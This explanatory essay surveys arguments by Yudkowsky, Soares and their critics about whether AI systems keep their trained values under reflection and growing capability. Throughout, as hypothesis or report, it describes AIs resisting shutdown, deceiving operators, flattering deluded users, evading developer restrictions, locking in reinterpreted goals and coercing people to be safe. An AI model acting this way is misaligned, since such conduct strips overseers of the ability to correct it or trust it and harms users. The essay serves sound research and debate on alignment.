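# Would an AI reason its way out of its trained values? The arguments of Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics

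## What it means for a goal to survive self-examination

Companies train AI systems to behave in particular ways, such as telling the truth and refusing dangerous requests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that such values would last once an AI could examine and revise its own goals. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit of which Soares is president. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but by MIRI's own account he realised within about three years that making such an AI share human values would be a problem. His blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to LessWrong, the community forum where much of this debate takes place. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development until someone solves the problem of making AI share human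 values.

A language model acquires whatever values it has in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue text in almost any voice, kind or cruel. Developers then show it examples of the behaviour they want, or reward the good answers it produces, and the weights are adjusted further to make that behaviour more likely. Developers may describe the values they intend at great length, but training still works by changing the weights, and they judge mostly from the model's behaviour what values it has learned. This leaves open how the model will generalise, meaning how it will behave in situations unlike those in its training. Reflection, an agent's reasoning about its own goals and whether to keep, reinterpret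 or change them, could be one such situation.

### Ends, means and new facts

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. Everyday English uses "want" for both, which is why Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) separates them with a small piece of mathematics. Someone's sister has pneumonia. The agent assigns a utility of 1 to her survival and 0 to her death, and believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

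EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

Penicillin scores 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0.3, so the agent gives her the drug. Now suppose the agent learns that she has a severe allergy and that penicillin would cut her chance of survival to 0.1. The drug now scores lower than doing nothing, so the agent withholds it. The agent no longer wants to give her penicillin, but it still values her survival at 1 and her death at 0.

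In standard decision theory, an agent's utility function assigns a number to each complete outcome, and its probability function represents how likely it thinks each action is to bring about each outcome. New evidence can change these probabilities, but the rule for learning from evidence doesn't change the utility function. The agent can therefore revise all its plans and drop any number of instrumental goals while keeping the same terminal goals.

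People don't always keep means and ends separate. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who drives to the grocery store only to buy groceries but, after a hundred trips, has grown fond of the drive and values it partly for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to mix means and ends too, in their own ways, and this matters later in the argument. The simpler case, in which means and ends stay separate, comes first because the central definitions depend on it.

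### Consistent and stable

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another agent to take over its work, can choose how it or its successor will think. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given that choice, it would construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. Reflective consistency is weaker. A feature is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would approve of a successor that also has it, even if the agent would approve of successors without it too.

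Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between reflective consistency and reflective stability with the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. (A maximiser takes only the best plan it can find.) Suppose the threshold is 10 and the satisficer is considering three designs for its successor. By its own utility function, it expects 4 from a faulty machine, 12 from another satisficer and 50 from a maximiser. It rejects the faulty machine and approves of the other satisficer, so satisficing is reflectively consistent. But the maximiser also meets the threshold, and the rule contains no upper limit and no preference for modest successors. The agent may just as well build the maximiser, so satisficing is not reflectively stable.

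The example has some practical importance, because a satisficer looks safer to build than a maximiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent with a target of 9 expected paperclips. Once the agent is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, it has met its target and has no reason to turn the rest of the universe into more paperclips. That restraint lasts only if the agent chooses a successor that shares it.

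Some features fail even the weaker test. Causal decision theory, for example, tells an agent to choose the act whose effects will be best. When an agent that follows this rule must deal with others who can predict its behavior, it can often do better by adopting a different rule in advance, so it would not approve of an unmodified copy of itself.

A goal can be reflectively stable without being good. An AI that wants only paperclips is reflectively stable in that respect, since it would build only other paperclip-makers, and a person might much prefer it to be unstable. The qualification "in some regard" matters because an agent can be stable in its goals but unstable in how it makes decisions.

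### The Gandhi argument

The usual argument that goals are stable takes the form of a story, which Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, tells briefly. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Its steps are these:

1. Gandhi does not want people to die.
2. He knows what the pill does.
3. He predicts that, if he takes it, his future self will want to kill and will act on the wish.
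4. He rates that future by the preferences he has now, before taking the pill.
5. By those preferences it is a bad outcome, and refusing the pill avoids it. So he refuses.

The argument does not depend on Gandhi's kindness. Every step also holds for a paperclip maximiser offered a rewrite that would make it indifferent to paperclips. Omohundro (2008) had already concluded in *The basic AI drives* that almost all rational systems of this kind will protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed for some exceptional ones that would want to change them.

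In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formally modelled agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. They concluded that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent without this foresight may rewrite itself carelessly because it assumes that its later behaviour will not change.

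Everitt and colleagues use a chess example to show how an agent with foresight can still go wrong if it judges the future by the wrong utility function. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 for playing well, and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that, by its current function, it expects an average of 0.6 if it plays on normally and 0.1 if it makes the change, since it would then play worse chess. If it scores each future by the function it will have then, it makes the change, because 1 is more than 0.6. If it scores both futures by its current function, it prefers to play on. Everitt and colleagues proved that when an agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function, every optimal policy leaves it essentially unmodified. The proof covers idealised agents with an explicit utility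 function, which no language model is known to have.

Some philosophers deny that being rational commits an agent to preserving its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent which abandons a goal does not neglect a required means to any goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. One can reply that the agent still has the goal when it decides to drop it, and can see that dropping it will prevent the goal's achievement. This reply seems right for any agent that ranks whole futures by what it wants now. But ranking futures that way is an additional fact about how the agent works, which Everitt and colleagues had to write into their conditions, and it does not follow from the bare idea of choosing suitable means. The paper therefore limits the Gandhi argument to agents that rank futures this way, but does not refute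 it.

### Equally stable goals, good and bad

If Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser would each keep their values after examining them, reflection alone does not favour one over the other. Yudkowsky calls a feature of an AI a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" when it could be set in several ways and the AI would approve of whichever setting it had. He contrasts this with ignorance. An AI that misunderstands general relativity has a reason to correct the mistake under nearly any goal, because accurate beliefs would help it succeed, so a developer can expect a self-improving AI to do so unprompted. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to change its goal, because wanting paperclips is a fault only by somebody else's standard.

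The book's supplement makes the same point with an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When this AI examines its goal, it sees that pursuing the goal leads to enormous cheesecakes, which is what it wants. It can understand that its makers intended something else. That knowledge becomes part of its picture of the world and may help it predict what the makers will do next, but it does not automatically change the AI's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice that its values were flawed and repair them.

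Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that keeps modifying itself will eventually settle into reflective equilibrium, the state in which further reflection no longer changes its core preferences. That definition doesn't require the end state to be good. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a morality that revises itself until it calls for no further change is judged only by its own standards throughout, and that it could stop at many different points, some of them nasty.

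Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted the concept in a comment on Yudkowsky's page but disputed how much of a problem it poses. He argued that developers need not find the right settings in advance if they can build a system that wants to defer to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach after reflection. The system might then replace its interim settings with the ones people endorse. It would be close to what the field calls corrigible, meaning willing to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down. Christiano thought this approach significantly more promising. For it to work, the wish to defer would itself have to survive the system's reflection.

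### Why a trained system may have no settled goal to protect

This seems to count against the worry that an AI would reason its way out of its trained values. If agents protect their goals, an AI trained to be honest should refuse to become dishonest, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent will protect a coherent goal that it really has, but that training may not produce such a goal. In a post on MIRI's website, *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition...”* (2023), Soares expects the first minds that people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate component that holds the goal and directs everything else. Their eventual behaviour would depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He expects such a mind to have organised itself around a particular goal by the time it becomes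 a full superintelligence, and by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

So the two claims concern different periods. Values are loose early on and fixed later, and the danger is that they become fixed in the wrong form. Soares wrote the post to clear up a misunderstanding and said he did not intend it as an argument, so it explains what he believes but leaves his reasons for elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out a good outcome, since a tangle of values that sorts itself out unpredictably could end up favouring honesty. The pessimistic conclusion needs a further premise about what is in the tangle. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will consist largely of proxies, which are drives that produced the rewarded behaviour in training but differ from what the trainers intended.

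"Reasoning its way out of its values" can then describe three quite different events.

An AI might value honesty for its own sake and still give it up because of an argument. People sometimes change in this way. The supplement mentions people who saw no reason to care about slavery because the victims were not of their tribe, and who later came to think it mattered. A standard decision-theoretic agent could not change like this, because arguments can change only its probabilities, not its utilities. It would need something more, such as preferences about how its preferences should change, or uncertainty about its own utilities. Even then, the Gandhi argument would apply to the higher-level preferences, since they would determine which arguments could move the agent.

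Or the AI might have two real values that conflict. Suppose training has left it with a drive to please users and a drive to tell the truth, and that each prevails about half the time. On reflection, it finds that it cares three times as much about pleasing people. Its current habits yield 5 units of each, which it scores as 3 × 5 + 5 = 20. Telling the truth only when truth is welcome would yield 8 units of pleasing and 1 of truth, for a score of 25, so the AI adopts that policy. It still gives truth the same weight as before, but now sacrifices it in nearly every conflict. A reader commenting on erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010) applies similar reasoning to a depressed man who would refuse a pill because he does not want to be deluded. He might still take it if he also cares about the family his depression harms. The more values an agent has, the less we can infer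 from the simple Gandhi story about whether any one of them will survive.

The remaining possibility is that the AI never held the value. The supplement's example is curiosity. An impulse to investigate things is a rough substitute for calculating how much a piece of information would improve later decisions. Once an AI can do the calculation, it may conclude, correctly, that it no longer needs the impulse, and remove it. Most people would refuse to give up their curiosity for that reason, because they have come to care about it for itself. They endorse it, meaning that they approve of a value they already have after examining it. An AI without such an attachment would lose nothing it values by removing the impulse, and its terminal goals would stay the same. It would accept the edit by the same logic that led Gandhi to refuse the pill, since its terminal goals are better served without the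 impulse.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends mainly on conflict and habit, and very little on the AI being persuaded to change its goals. It is therefore harder to dismiss by pointing out that a rational agent would guard its goals. It is also hard to check in advance. As long as honesty is rewarded, an AI that tells the truth because it values truth will give a developer the same answers as one that does so because truth-telling has always been rewarded.

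## The sharp left turn: why trained behaviour may fail as abilities grow

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will at some stage begin to work far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects the difference between valuing honesty and merely having the habit of it to show then. He and Yudkowsky also state a general rule that capabilities generalise further than alignment, the degree to which an AI pursues what its makers intended.

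Soares wrote the post mainly to explain his position and left much of the defence for elsewhere, but it contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards behaviour, so it can leave an AI with proxies instead of the goals its trainers had in mind.
2. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so AIs that learn from them are drawn towards a common structure of thought.
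3. Nothing comparable draws an AI's goals towards the intended ones.
4. Effective thinking also gives an AI reasons to override the restraints it learned in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI keeps running, for example, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
5. So when the AI's abilities spread to new areas they keep working, and its good behaviour fails.

Yudkowsky had given most of these reasons earlier the same year in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website. He explains there that training corrects beliefs better than goals because reality "hits back" at a mistaken belief. For example, one AI in training might want to help people while another wants their approval. In every training conversation the helpful answer also wins approval, so both earn full marks and neither goal changes. If both are wrong about the safe dose of a drug, both lose marks and training corrects the mistake.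 After millions of examples, both have accurate beliefs about medicine, but the second still wants only approval.

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't fix this by including dangerous situations in training, because they would have to let an AI do something lethal and then penalise it. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions therefore has to hold in dangerous ones that the AI has never encountered. Some problems may not appear in safe conditions at all. Yudkowsky's rough guess is that if deliberate deception of developers is typical in when it appears, about half of all the problems will first appear after AIs have started to deceive.

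### Hunger and contraception

Both writers rely heavily on human evolution, the only case of general intelligence that anyone has been able to study from start to finish. Natural selection favours genes that spread. Inclusive genetic fitness measures an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They had no concept of fitness, so they could not have pursued it. Hunger and desire were proxies for fitness, and they worked well in ancestral conditions.

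Humans do have the concept of genetic fitness, and could in principle eat only as much as reproduction requires, but hardly anyone wants to. People even invented contraception so they could enjoy sex without having children. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not similarly eager to replace their love of good food with calculations about fitness, and he expects the same of other minds.

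Yudkowsky also argues that the link between desire and reproduction broke late in human history. He estimates that farming arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human ascent, and even farming did not break the link. A later burst of technology did, and it was very fast by the standards of natural selection. An observer in the year 1000 could have looked at the whole human record and concluded that people were reliably devoted to having children.

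Humans never valued genetic fitness, so nobody had to argue them out of it. If the analogy holds, an AI could depart from the values its developers intended without changing its mind, because it would never have held them.

### OpenMind

To show how this would look from inside a company, Soares invents one called OpenMind, which trains its AIs in video games and other simulated settings. OpenMind describes an objective in English and the AI pursues it. The company trains the AI to let characters who stand in for its operators remove it from a game. It also trains the AI not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, hoping to teach it to limit its side effects. The AI learns to give correct answers to moral dilemmas as well. OpenMind concludes from these results that alignment was easy.

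Then the AI's abilities spread beyond the games. OpenMind had also trained it out of a tendency to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that lesson carries over because accurate expectations help everywhere. Effective thinking works against the lesson about shutdown, so that lesson does not carry over, and the AI starts wanting to stay on and to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

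Yudkowsky compares asking a goal-directed AI to allow shutdown to asking a system that has mastered addition to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might instil the exception for familiar problems, but he thinks it would very probably break on unfamiliar ones. He reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that neither resists shutdown nor tries to bring it about, and did not find one. That failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it concerns idealised agents, which a trained network need not resemble.

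A sharp left turn does not require an AI to redesign itself. Soares allows that self-improvement could cause one, but humans became far more capable than other animals while understanding very little about their own brains and being unable to rebuild them. He has in mind intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", the kind humans have and chimpanzees lack.

Ordinary training might even produce the change. *Sharp Left Turn*, a reader's review of Soares's post, describes a network that begins as a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goals. A more unified agent would score better, so training pushes the network towards becoming one. Training favours any unified agent that scores well, whatever its goals, so the reviewer concludes that the goals the old habits served don't influence the new agent's. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem, and this conclusion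 is doubtful. Training changes a network in small steps, so the new agent would have to develop from the old habits and might well inherit something from them.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they have learned dies with them. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second over a generation of 20 years:

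2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution makes one update in the same time. Once humans could pass on what they learned through culture, even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. By contrast, AI developers put their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns, so there is no comparable body of discarded learning that could suddenly start to accumulate.

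Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained system going wrong in new conditions. Brains keep learning throughout life, so an ancestral human and a modern one are separate learners who grew up in different surroundings. A difference between them is weak evidence of how a single system will behave when its surroundings change.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects that Pope goes too far in ruling out evolution as evidence of any kind. He argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same. A reader of Pope's essay objected that humans had culture long before farming, yet farming societies then pulled far ahead of other human groups, which suggests that removing one bottleneck is not the full explanation. Yudkowsky had expected objections like Pope's, and he warns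 in his list against dismissing the only known case in which an outer process of selection produced a general intelligence.

Pope's account seriously weakens the case for a sudden leap in ability. It weakens the claim about proxies less, because that claim doesn't depend on evolution. Two goals that earn the same reward in training will look the same to the trainer, however fast abilities grow. A comment on Soares's post objects to the proxy claim on the grounds that humans are among the most successful species ever at spreading their genes. That is true so far, but Soares's claim is about what people want, and a species that pursues proxies can spread its genes for a long time before it learns to satisfy those proxies without doing so.

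Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison, because developers choose what to reward and can change it as they go. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them ran the breeding programme carefully, these traits might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. By then, there might be far more capable help in dealing with the breakdown.

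*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares dog breeding to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and a stronger hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The post argues that gradient descent should do better still, because it changes each weight in a useful direction while breeders must wait for a lucky mutation. It concedes that very intelligent dogs might not be safe, because they might replace humanity with owners who loved them more.

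One member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, answered the breeding argument with the example of tigers. A tiger is bright orange, but its prey can hardly tell orange from green, so the colour didn't hurt its hunting. Selection shaped how the tiger looked to its prey and left the rest of its appearance free to vary. On this view, developers likewise shape only the behaviour they think to test, and an AI can vary in many more ways than a dog.

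The reply is incomplete, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit the data, rather than a random one of all the rules that would pass a test. This makes an elaborate hidden goal less likely than the tiger example suggests. But a simple rule can still be the wrong one. Yudkowsky points out in his list that human raters make systematic mistakes, so the rule that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes. An AI that aimed at high ratings would then fit the data better than one that aimed at good answers. This seems a more solid reason to expect proxies than the history of apes, and developers can study the problem and partly correct it.

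### Science without stubbornness

Soares's argument also depends on an AI developing skill and determined goal pursuit at about the same time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned this in a comment on Soares's post. He granted that accurate thinking and coherent goal pursuit, which includes avoiding shutdown, each have a common structure. But he asked why an AI shouldn't become superhumanly good at science well before it pursues goals that coherently.

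Ngo suggested that scientific skill and coherent goal pursuit may be only distantly related, as matter and energy are. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but it takes an enormous amount of energy to make a human-sized pile of matter. Someone who knew of the equivalence before the industrial revolution might have wrongly predicted that people who could harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. Ngo had the impression that Yudkowsky sees scientific skill and goal pursuit as basically one structure, since both consist in finding actions that lead to a chosen result. If Ngo is right, there could be a long period in which AIs do excellent research, including on alignment, without resisting correction.

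Other comments on the post dispute the claim that nothing draws goals in a good direction. One suggests that a trained network contains many partial values, each active in different situations, and that it must reconcile them to act coherently. It would weigh them against each other and look for cases where a proposed compromise went badly wrong, much as moral philosophers do. The commenter thinks the resulting pull towards good goals may be stronger than the pull towards capability. But two networks could apply the same procedure to different values and reach different results, so the proposal helps only if the values are mostly good to begin with.

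The risk also depends on how fast abilities grow. If they grow gradually, developers can test an AI after each small gain and correct it before the next, so its trained restraints never have to work in situations far from those it was trained on. Pope expects this to work. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the 88 pairings would interfere catastrophically, though he wanted researchers to measure it. He was more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, since that could move them away from human values. Even if progress is gradual, AIs may reach a level where people can no longer tell whether an AI's work is good, which would limit how well they can correct it.

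Some writers argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities, the reverse of Soares's rule. It is often easier to recognise a good outcome than to produce one, so an AI's sense of what people want might extend to situations it lacks the skill to handle. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, reviewed both positions in 2025 and concluded that the optimistic rule fits AIs that learn under close human supervision, while Soares's fits AIs that learn and act autonomously. An AI that spends months teaching itself by trial and error will discover which of its methods fail, even if nobody is watching, but it will not discover in the same way that it wants the wrong thing. On this view, how long an AI learns unsupervised matters more than how intelligent it is.

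### What would change Soares's mind

Soares anticipated the complaint that no evidence could count against his view. In a footnote he says that he would not ignore contrary evidence, but he states in advance that he would not count a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers others. He also expects AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, which would give people a false sense of security.

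He names three things that could change his mind. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model. Another is seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. The third is full superintelligence without a turn, but he thinks that would come too late to matter. He admits that sceptics of his view are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient.

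The footnote is candid, but it leaves Soares's prediction hard to test. Soares and Pope both expect good behaviour before any turn. Only the thresholds could distinguish their predictions in time, and without a list of them, nobody can hold Soares to one.

### The record to December 2026

AI abilities have since gone far beyond anything that existed when he wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Understanding AI* reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).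 No training example could have contained the answer, so this is generalisation in a strong sense. But computer checking also lets an AI practise mathematics with reliable correction, so success there is weaker evidence about fields such as bioengineering, where feedback is slow and expensive.

AI models have a mixed record of behaviour. Many respond well to people in distress. The post on selective breeding describes models that recognise a user's irrational belief and gently steer the user back towards reality. The same post reports that the most common failure is to endorse the delusion, and attributes this to training that also rewards models for pleasing users. It also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Some AI agents have also worked around their developers' restrictions.

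Flattery of deluded users is good evidence that models learn proxies, because the model has learned to please when its makers wanted it to help. It is not evidence of a sharp left turn, since it appears in ordinary conversation and needs no leap in ability. Emergent misalignment counts partly against both sides. It shows that conduct can generalise very widely from a little training, which one would not expect from Soares's rule, but also that it can spread in a direction nobody intended. Agents that evade restrictions come closer to what he described, but they may do so because training rewarded them for finishing tasks by any means. He specifically predicted an AI that discards a restraint because it sees why the restraint stands in the way of its goals.

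So far, AIs have grown more capable without a general collapse of their trained behaviour. This should count somewhat against any version of the argument in which research at the level of the best human experts is enough to cause the turn. It is weaker evidence against a version that requires long stretches of unsupervised action in the physical world, because AIs have had much less opportunity for that.

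## How reflecting on its goals could change what an AI wants

Long stretches of unsupervised work would also give an AI time to think about its own goals. Yudkowsky, Soares and others have proposed several ways this could change what it wants. Some require an AI that can rewrite itself, but others require little more than an AI that has a memory and tends to ask why it has the goals it does.

### Impulses, accidents and partly good values

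In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI may drop its curiosity once it can calculate what a piece of information is worth. Suppose an AI can take a job that certainly pays 10, or one that pays 20 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky job is worth 8 on average, so the AI takes the safe one. If it could first find out whether the risky job will pay, it would expect

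0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14

The information is therefore worth 4. An AI that can do this calculation will investigate only when that costs less than 4. An AI driven by curiosity might instead pay 5 for the answer, or neglect a dull question worth asking. If the AI removes its curiosity, it also loses any interest in useless things. Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness is at similar risk. An AI might have learned kindness as a rough way to win cooperation, and later find that it can work out case by case when cooperation benefits it.

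Calculation takes time and computing power, though, so a quick impulse that is usually right may be worth keeping even for an AI that could do the calculation. This is not very reassuring, because an AI that kept honesty only for this reason would drop it wherever it stopped being useful. The premise that the AI would feel no attachment to the impulse is more doubtful. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who love knowledge for its own sake, and some of that attitude might carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply only in general terms that AIs work very differently from people and so will probably relate differently to their own impulses.

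Yudkowsky and Soares also expect chance to play a part. They know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had one day at age five, six or seven, and who doubt that the thought was inevitable. Similarly, a small twist in the thinking of an AI that has just begun to modify itself might decide which of its drives wins, so knowing the drives in advance would not be enough to predict the result. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who study our ancestors a million years ago and try to predict what humans will eventually value. The aliens would have to foresee which moral arguments people would invent and which ones they would find persuasive.

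Adults' memories of childhood are weak evidence about how values form, and an accident could favour a good drive as easily as a bad one. Developers can at least look for this effect by running the same model many times from the same starting point and comparing the values it ends up with.

Some human values might get into an AI alongside the strange ones. In a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mostly would not expect such values to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. Values that did survive could still distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony if they had the power. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit humans to suit its other preferences.

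### Asking what the top goal is for

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes how an AI's goals could change through reflection, without the AI rewriting itself. Herd, an alignment researcher who used to work in neuroscience, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on a large language model (LLM). His example is SuperClaude, an imaginary successor to Claude that works roughly like a smart, focused person and remembers a little more than earlier models. It is helpful, harmless and honest, and Herd assumes that it has no hidden goal.

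Suppose a user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product. It collects reviews, separates the real ones from the fakes, and then considers why it did so. It was trying to judge the product, because the user had asked it to. SuperClaude could then hand over its results, or it could go on to consider why it does what users ask.

Developers want agents to question the lower steps of a plan in this way, because an agent that forgets why it is doing something wastes a lot of work. The user's request differs from those steps only in its label. When SuperClaude looks for a goal above the request, it finds none clearly stated, because whatever goals it has are spread across its weights.

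Herd accepts that an agent has no reason to question its top goal if the only result would be to change it. But an agent that understands its goal poorly will probably pursue it badly, so it has a reason to find out what the goal is. The Gandhi argument therefore gives less protection here than one might expect, because Gandhi knows what he values and what the pill would do to him, while SuperClaude would think it was only reading a vague instruction more carefully.

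The AI might conclude that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its creators intended. It would then hand over the reviews and carry on much as before.

SuperClaude might instead conclude that harmlessness outranks its other values and requires it to force people to be safe. In training, harmlessness meant such things as refusing to help someone make a weapon. SuperClaude never had the power to stop people from harming one another, so its training didn't settle whether harmlessness would require that. If it asks what its values would imply if it ran the world, it has to work out the answer itself. Someone deciding whether to give a stranger five dollars may think ahead to the next hundred strangers, but people rarely imagine cases as remote as ruling the world, because such cases seldom matter to them. A powerful AI might consider these cases relevant, and imagining them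 could take it far beyond its training even while its actual surroundings stayed the same.

If SuperClaude can remember its conclusion, one such episode might be enough. Herd adds that an agent with several goals has a reason to decide which matter most and protect them once it realises they could change. Doing so could make a bad interpretation permanent. In a single long session, Herd pressed Claude Opus 4.1 to reason about its goals, and the model came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them.

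Herd also gives reasons for hope. A nice model will tend to choose nice goals. It might decide that it has no goal beyond following instructions, or that it need not look for one. Developers could provoke reasoning about goals during training and teach the model to avoid it, and a separate AI could review the model's plans before it acts or saves anything to memory. These measures might work for long enough that people could get SuperClaude's help with aligning its successors. Herd doubts that ordinary training on tasks would be enough. Such training penalises goal changes only when they occur, so it has less effect as they become rare. The model may then resist changing its goals only as strongly as the situations in training required.

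A reader of the post objected that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask themselves whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide to stop, and the reader believed that nearly all hunger strikers still drink. Companies have used an enormous amount of computing power to train models to follow instructions, so that goal may be similarly hard to remove. This is a good reply to the idea that an AI would abandon instruction-following, but it is less effective against reinterpretation, which the reader accepted as a possible problem. An AI could give an instruction a meaning its author never intended and still consider itself obedient, while a thirsty person has no similar option because only water ends thirst.

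### What experiments have found

As of September 2025, Herd could find no experiment that directly tested how reasoning about its goals affects a model. The closest was in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, by Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024). The paper starts from a skill that any long project requires, knowing when to give up on an approach.

Lucassen and colleagues picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest aim at the top and its present action at the bottom. The agent should step back to a higher level exactly when replanning from there, with everything it now knows, would change what it does. They call this rule "counterfactual priority change". An agent wastes time if it steps back too soon and works out the same plan again, or if it steps back too late and keeps working on a plan it will abandon. They therefore expect more capable agents to follow the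 rule more closely. But suppose an agent would give up its loyalty to its developers if it ever examined that loyalty. Examining it would then change what the agent does, so under the rule the agent should examine it.

People are a partial counterexample to the idea that an agent good at stepping back from small plans will also question its largest ones. Someone who can't find their keys soon tries another room, but may spend twenty years in a career they would leave after an hour's honest thought.

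On this account, an AI is at risk if it steps back according to the rule and has preferences it would change if it examined them. Lucassen and colleagues looked for signs of both in OpenAI's models of the time.

To test stepping back, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations and told them to try factoring first, using the quadratic formula only if necessary. They cut each solution off at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before the point where it had actually switched, roughly as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed almost the opposite pattern. The equations were supposed to be unsolvable by factoring, but both examples printed in the paper have simple factors. For instance, 2*x*² − 32*x* + 78 equals 2(*x* − 3)(*x* − 13). A model that switched on such an equation was giving up on a method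 that worked. The answers also varied considerably with the wording of the question, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily.

They also tested four models on a game with three levers, whose average payouts were 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently best, and none reliably settled on the lever with the highest average.

The researchers tested preferences with the card game Dominion. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compared every pair of cards in 50 random sets of six. Sometimes their choices formed a cycle, as when a player prefers Market to Smithy, Smithy to Village, and Village to Market. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and chose to remove every one the researchers showed it. GPT-3.5-turbo did so less reliably.

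The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in preference instability, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 having fewer cycles. The discussion section is more cautious and describes the smaller number of cycles as difficult to interpret. An AI that tries to avoid contradictions might well drop a value that conflicts with its others. But the test did not show a change of goal, because a player who corrects a muddled opinion about cards still wants to win. None of the three tests involved asking a model to examine its highest-level goal.

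An experiment from November 2026 comes closer. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. Stroganov told the models to make themselves better in some of the 54 runs and happier in others, and gave them no aim in the rest.

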